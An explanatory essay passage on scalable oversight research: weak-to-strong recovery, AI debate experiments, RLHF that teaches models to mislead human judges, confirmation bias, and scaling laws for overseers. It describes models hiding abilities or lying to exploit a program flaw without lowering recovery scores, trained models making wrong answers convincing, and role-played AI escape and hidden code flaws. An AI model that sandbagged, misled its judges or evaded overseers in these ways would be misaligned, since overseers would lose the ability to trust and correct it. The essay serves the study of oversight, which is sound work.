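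Recovery would also be a poor way to detect such resistance. Suppose a model reviews 10,000 programs and lies about one so that it can exploit that program's flaw. Its accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points. If the teacher's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 90%, recovery drops by about 0.0003, which is too little to notice. A model that can tell tests from real work could avoid even that drop by lying only where nobody has the answer.

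A student that hides its abilities could even get a perfect score, because the ceiling comes from a copy of the same model, which might also hold back. If both could reach 90% but stop at 75%, and the teacher gets 60%, recovery is 15 ÷ 15 = 1. The supervisors would wrongly conclude that they had drawn out everything the model knew. Training on correct answers may well make it hard for a model to hold back, but that needs testing on models that are trying to do so.

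## From 2024: weak judges of strong models as the gap grows

A weak supervisor can also judge a strong model's answers one at a time, with other models helping it find errors, rather than relying on the strong model to see past the supervisor's mistakes. Debate is one way to provide that help, but the evidence for it before 2024 was mixed. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) note that short debates between people had not helped judges much with reading questions. Later debates between skilled people did help, but the benefit disappeared when GPT-4 debated instead.

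### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got much better results from AI debaters. Each question was about a science-fiction story and came with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Two copies of a model that could read the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and then a judge who could not read it chose an answer. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text. Other judges heard from a single adviser, which the researchers told to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

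| What the judge had | AI judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The story itself | 92.5% | about 89% or more |

Guessing would score 50%. For AI judges, debate covered about three-fifths of the distance between having no help and reading the story.

Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive, mainly by having them write up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more than the other side. With a single adviser, judges became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive. Persuasive skill therefore seems to help judges if an opponent can answer back, at least when both sides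 are equally persuasive.

People also had a fairly good sense of when to trust their own verdicts. In the debates run by Khan and colleagues, human judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those were correct.

However, the debaters' only advantage over the judge was that they had the story, so the judge did not have to follow reasoning beyond its own ability. The software that verified quotations also mattered a great deal. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a dishonest debater could make up another story in which its answer was right. Many disputes have no text that software can check so easily.

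### When the judge has the same information

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of problems. They used nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models of different strengths as judges. In three sets, as in the earlier experiment, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. In the others, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so its only disadvantage was that it was less capable.

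Debate helped when the judge lacked the article, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. But every judge did better still when it could read the article itself. On the text questions where nobody had extra information, the benefit mostly disappeared:

| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | lower |
| GPT-3.5 | higher |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | no clear difference |
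| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | lower |

These questions more closely resemble the problem of supervising a system that reasons better than people do, so the result is disappointing. The middle two rows are the most relevant, because Gemini 1.5 Pro is no weaker than the debaters and Gemma 7B may be too weak to follow a debate. Kenton and colleagues remain optimistic, partly because developers train models to answer questions rather than to judge debates, and practice at judging might help. They also tested models that had not been trained to debate, whereas the original proposal was to use debate to train models.

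Debate beat a single adviser on every kind of question. This is easier when the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it believed. On the text questions without an article, the adviser picked the right answer 84% of the time. A judge who always agreed with it would also score 84% but would never correct a mistake. In practice, judges tended to agree with the adviser whether it was right or wrong. When a second debater opposed the chosen answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also some more of the right ones.

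That trade is attractive if the judge's verdicts will be used to train the model, because approving its mistakes teaches it to repeat them. But more persuasive debaters made judges only slightly more accurate, a weaker effect than Khan and colleagues had found. On questions without an article, there was hardly any trend.

### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's approval. The model can earn more approval by giving better answers or by making bad answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both effects. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paid people to judge the models' work from before and after training.

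For the reading task, 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students with experience in the language had ten minutes and could run the programs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them which version of the model they were judging.

The training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved the models' accuracy. People became much more likely to accept a wrong answer:

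| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers that people accepted | All verdicts that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, from a chatbot website's user ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, from careful judgements of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, from two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the second row, people ended up doing worse than chance. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and tested it a little more, so they had not become careless. The trained models' wrong answers came with more coherent arguments, and their faulty programs contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

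Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. Flaws in the reward seem to be the cause, because models that Wen and colleagues rewarded for being correct did improve, and misled people far less often when they were wrong. A technique that detects deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly did no better than chance on the models that had learned to mislead unprompted. So tests in which researchers tell a model to deceive may be a poor guide to how well a supervisor would catch errors that arise on their own.

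The judges might have done better with hours instead of minutes, and Wen and colleagues did not test judges of different abilities. For programming, they also had too few human verdicts to train on, so they used the two easiest tests for each problem instead. Even so, the results are worrying for supervision because the models got better at winning approval without getting better at reading or programming, and this made their judges less reliable.

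### Judges who expect the model to be right

A supervisor who knows that a model is usually right may stop looking hard for its mistakes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how people's tendency to favour information that fits their existing beliefs affected their judgments of a model's answers.

They were responding partly to an earlier, more hopeful experiment. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right if the conversation went beyond one exchange. They suspect that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.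 This can produce a higher score than either the person or the model gets alone, but only while people know things that the model does not.

Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that most people could not answer, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people answered four questions, talked to a model about them and then answered again. They knew the model was right most of the time. Its own answers, which the researchers had collected beforehand, were right for exactly three of each person's four questions.

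| | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 55% |
| People after talking to the model | 71% |
| The model alone | 75% |

People would have done better by accepting the model's own answer every time. They gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's answer was wrong, but judging by the overall score, they also went wrong in about 100 of the 576 cases where it was right. Twenty of the 72 successes do not reflect skill at judging, because the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people noticed contradictions or pieced the answer together from the model's responses.

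Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them less inclined to adopt the model's own answer, and they did better on the questions it had got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference could be due to chance. In a second experiment, people who checked a model's answers by searching online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

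If a model is right 99% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it will also be right 99% of the time but will catch none of its mistakes. A judge's score therefore has to include how often the judge catches those mistakes, which become harder to study as they become rarer.

### Turning a gap in ability into a chance of success

Most of these experiments compare only a few judges and models, so they show little about how supervision changes as the gap grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this directly in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treated supervision as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it, and had many pairs of models play.

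They measured skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has rating *E*(overseer) and the other side has *E*(overseen), the overseer's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*E*(overseen) − *E*(overseer))/400)).

| Overseer's deficit in rating | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

The odds depend only on the difference in ratings, and each 400 points added to the overseer's deficit multiplies the odds against it by ten. At a deficit of 400 the odds are 10 to 1, so the overseer has a 1 in 11 chance of winning.

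Engels and colleagues gave each model a rating for general ability and a separate rating for each role in each game. They took the general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies and vote for the better one. They proposed that skill in a game follows a three-part curve as general ability increases. Below some minimum ability, a model cannot play properly and its skill stays at a floor. Above that, skill rises in a straight line until it reaches a ceiling, after which extra ability makes no difference.

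A simple counting game shows why there can be a ceiling. Two players take turns counting up from 1, each saying one to four numbers per turn, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who ends turns on 1, 6, 11 and 16 can always reach 21 on the next turn. A model that has found this rule can't lose when it goes first. Engels and colleagues had models write programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings broadly followed the three-part curve.

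A ceiling on skill helps the weaker side because the stronger side gains nothing from ability above it. Suppose that in a game, skill equals general ability up to a ceiling of 1,300 for both roles. An overseer rated 1,200 has a 36% chance of winning against a model rated 1,300. If the model's general ability rises to 2,000, the overseer's chance is still 36%, whereas without a ceiling it would be about 1%. But a ceiling on the overseer's own skill hurts the overseer, because it can no longer keep up with an opponent that is still improving.

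### Who gains more from being smarter?

Engels and colleagues applied this to four games:

- In debate, the overseer is a judge who has to decide which of two debaters is right.
- In Mafia, a party game, five villagers talk and vote to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In a code-review game, the overseer has to spot a flaw that another model has deliberately hidden in a program.
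- In a role-played story, the overseer works for a fictional AI company and tries to stop its AI from escaping. A third model narrates and decides what happens.

| Game | Effect of more general ability on the overseer | Effect on the model it oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | clear improvement | little or none |
| Mafia | larger improvement | smaller improvement |
| Code review | slight improvement | large improvement |
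| Escape story | clear improvement | little or none |

In three of the four games, extra ability helped the overseer more than it helped the system being overseen. If this were true of supervision in general, it would help anyone whose overseers improve as fast as the systems they oversee. It would help human supervisors less, because their own abilities stay roughly the same.

Code review is the exception, and it is probably the game closest to a task that companies already need to supervise. The more capable models won more often there because more of the flaws they wrote worked. They were no better at hiding flaws, since the overseer was as likely to notice a working flaw whichever model had written it. But the programs were short and a person would often find the flaws obvious, so the game is weak evidence about large software projects.

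In debate, the judge's skill rose with ability on three of the four question sets, while both sides' skill stayed mostly flat on the fourth.

### Chains of overseers

If the capability gap is too large for one overseer, a developer might cross it in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. This is much like the plan to align one moderately superhuman model and have it help align the next.

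Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Using more steps makes each one easier but also adds more opportunities to fail. In the simplest case that Engels and colleagues studied, skill in both roles rises by one point for each point of general ability. The chance that a chain of *n* equal steps succeeds is then

[1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*G*/*n* − *A*)/400))]ⁿ,

where *G* is the general gap between the first overseer and the final system. *A* is the overseer's advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability. For a gap of 1,000 points, the formula gives these results:

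| Steps | Success if the overseer has no advantage | Success with an advantage of 800 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.28% | 72% |
| 3 | 0.21% | 82% |
| 6 | 0.05% | 86% |
| 10 | 0.004% | 84% |

Chains can therefore help a great deal, but only in a game that favours the overseer. An overseer with an 800-point advantage would beat an equally able opponent 99% of the time. With no advantage, its chance of winning even a very small step is close to 50%, and a longer chain only adds more steps it must win. Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is best in that case. When the game favours the overseer, the best number of steps rises with the gap in ability.

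They then used the lines they had fitted to the four games to estimate how often the best possible chain would cross a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Code review | 10.0% |
| Escape story | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, at 51.7%, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins. The escape story has the lowest rate, even though extra ability helps the overseer there and not its opponent, because an overseer that improves quickly can still start far behind. Success generally fell further as the gap grew. Engels and colleagues compare these results with other dangerous technologies, such as nuclear reactors, for which US regulators want the chance of core damage to be below 1 in 10,000 per year.

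### How far to trust the estimates

The success rates are rough extrapolations. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points (1,103 to 1,377), so no two models were 400 points apart. The estimates also assume that neither side reaches a ceiling, which could make them too pessimistic if the stronger side would reach one first. Nobody ran the chains, and the calculation treats each step as a separate game. In a real chain, a model that fooled its overseer would become the overseer at the next step, and models that share blind spots could all miss the same thing.

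The general rating is a questionable measure of ability too, since it depends on which replies people like. One of the rewards in the experiment by Wen and colleagues came from votes on the same website, and training on it made a model more convincing but not noticeably more accurate. Part of a high rating may therefore reflect skill at winning approval, which matters for supervision but is different from general ability.

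The models were also role-playing, since Engels and colleagues told them to deceive or escape. A model that can describe a clever escape in a story may be unable to carry one out, but a model with its own reasons to resist might try harder than one following a prompt. The experiments took place between February and April 2025, and the highest-rated model was a version of GPT-4o, which is far behind the models of late 2026. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that frontier models were becoming harder for the UK's AI Security Institute to monitor, in some respects faster than the institute had expected.

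### Judging work that has no answer key

Researchers could score all these judges because the questions about the stories had correct answers, the programs had tests, and the researchers knew which player was the Mafia. When such a check exists, a supervisor can often use it instead of relying on anyone's judgement. Supervision is hardest where no check exists, as with a proposal for research that nobody has done yet.

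Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in *TASTE* (August 2026), which asks models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would score 50%, and with only 92 pairs, 60% is only just compatible with guessing. The labels are also an uncertain standard, since humans disagree with them on almost a quarter of the pairs.

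*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 models on 502 choices that arise during long research and engineering tasks, and notes that many models change their answer when the two options swap places. It therefore asked every question in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times. Under this rule, a model that always picked the first option would score zero instead of the 50% it would get on an ordinary test, and random guessing would score 25%.

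Consistent answers can still differ from what people would choose. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) asked models which direction a research project should take next, using 80 comparisons drawn from 19 recent machine-learning papers. Models often preferred a different direction from the papers' authors, and several models shared some of these preferences. Trehan and Chopra do not treat the authors' choices as correct, so the models' choices may sometimes have been better. But because models can share preferences, asking a second model may not show which direction is better.

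This is a problem for any plan that relies on AI to work out how to supervise its successors. The AI would have to choose which safety problems to study and decide whether a proposed method would still work on a much more capable system. People might not find out whether it judged well until it was too late.
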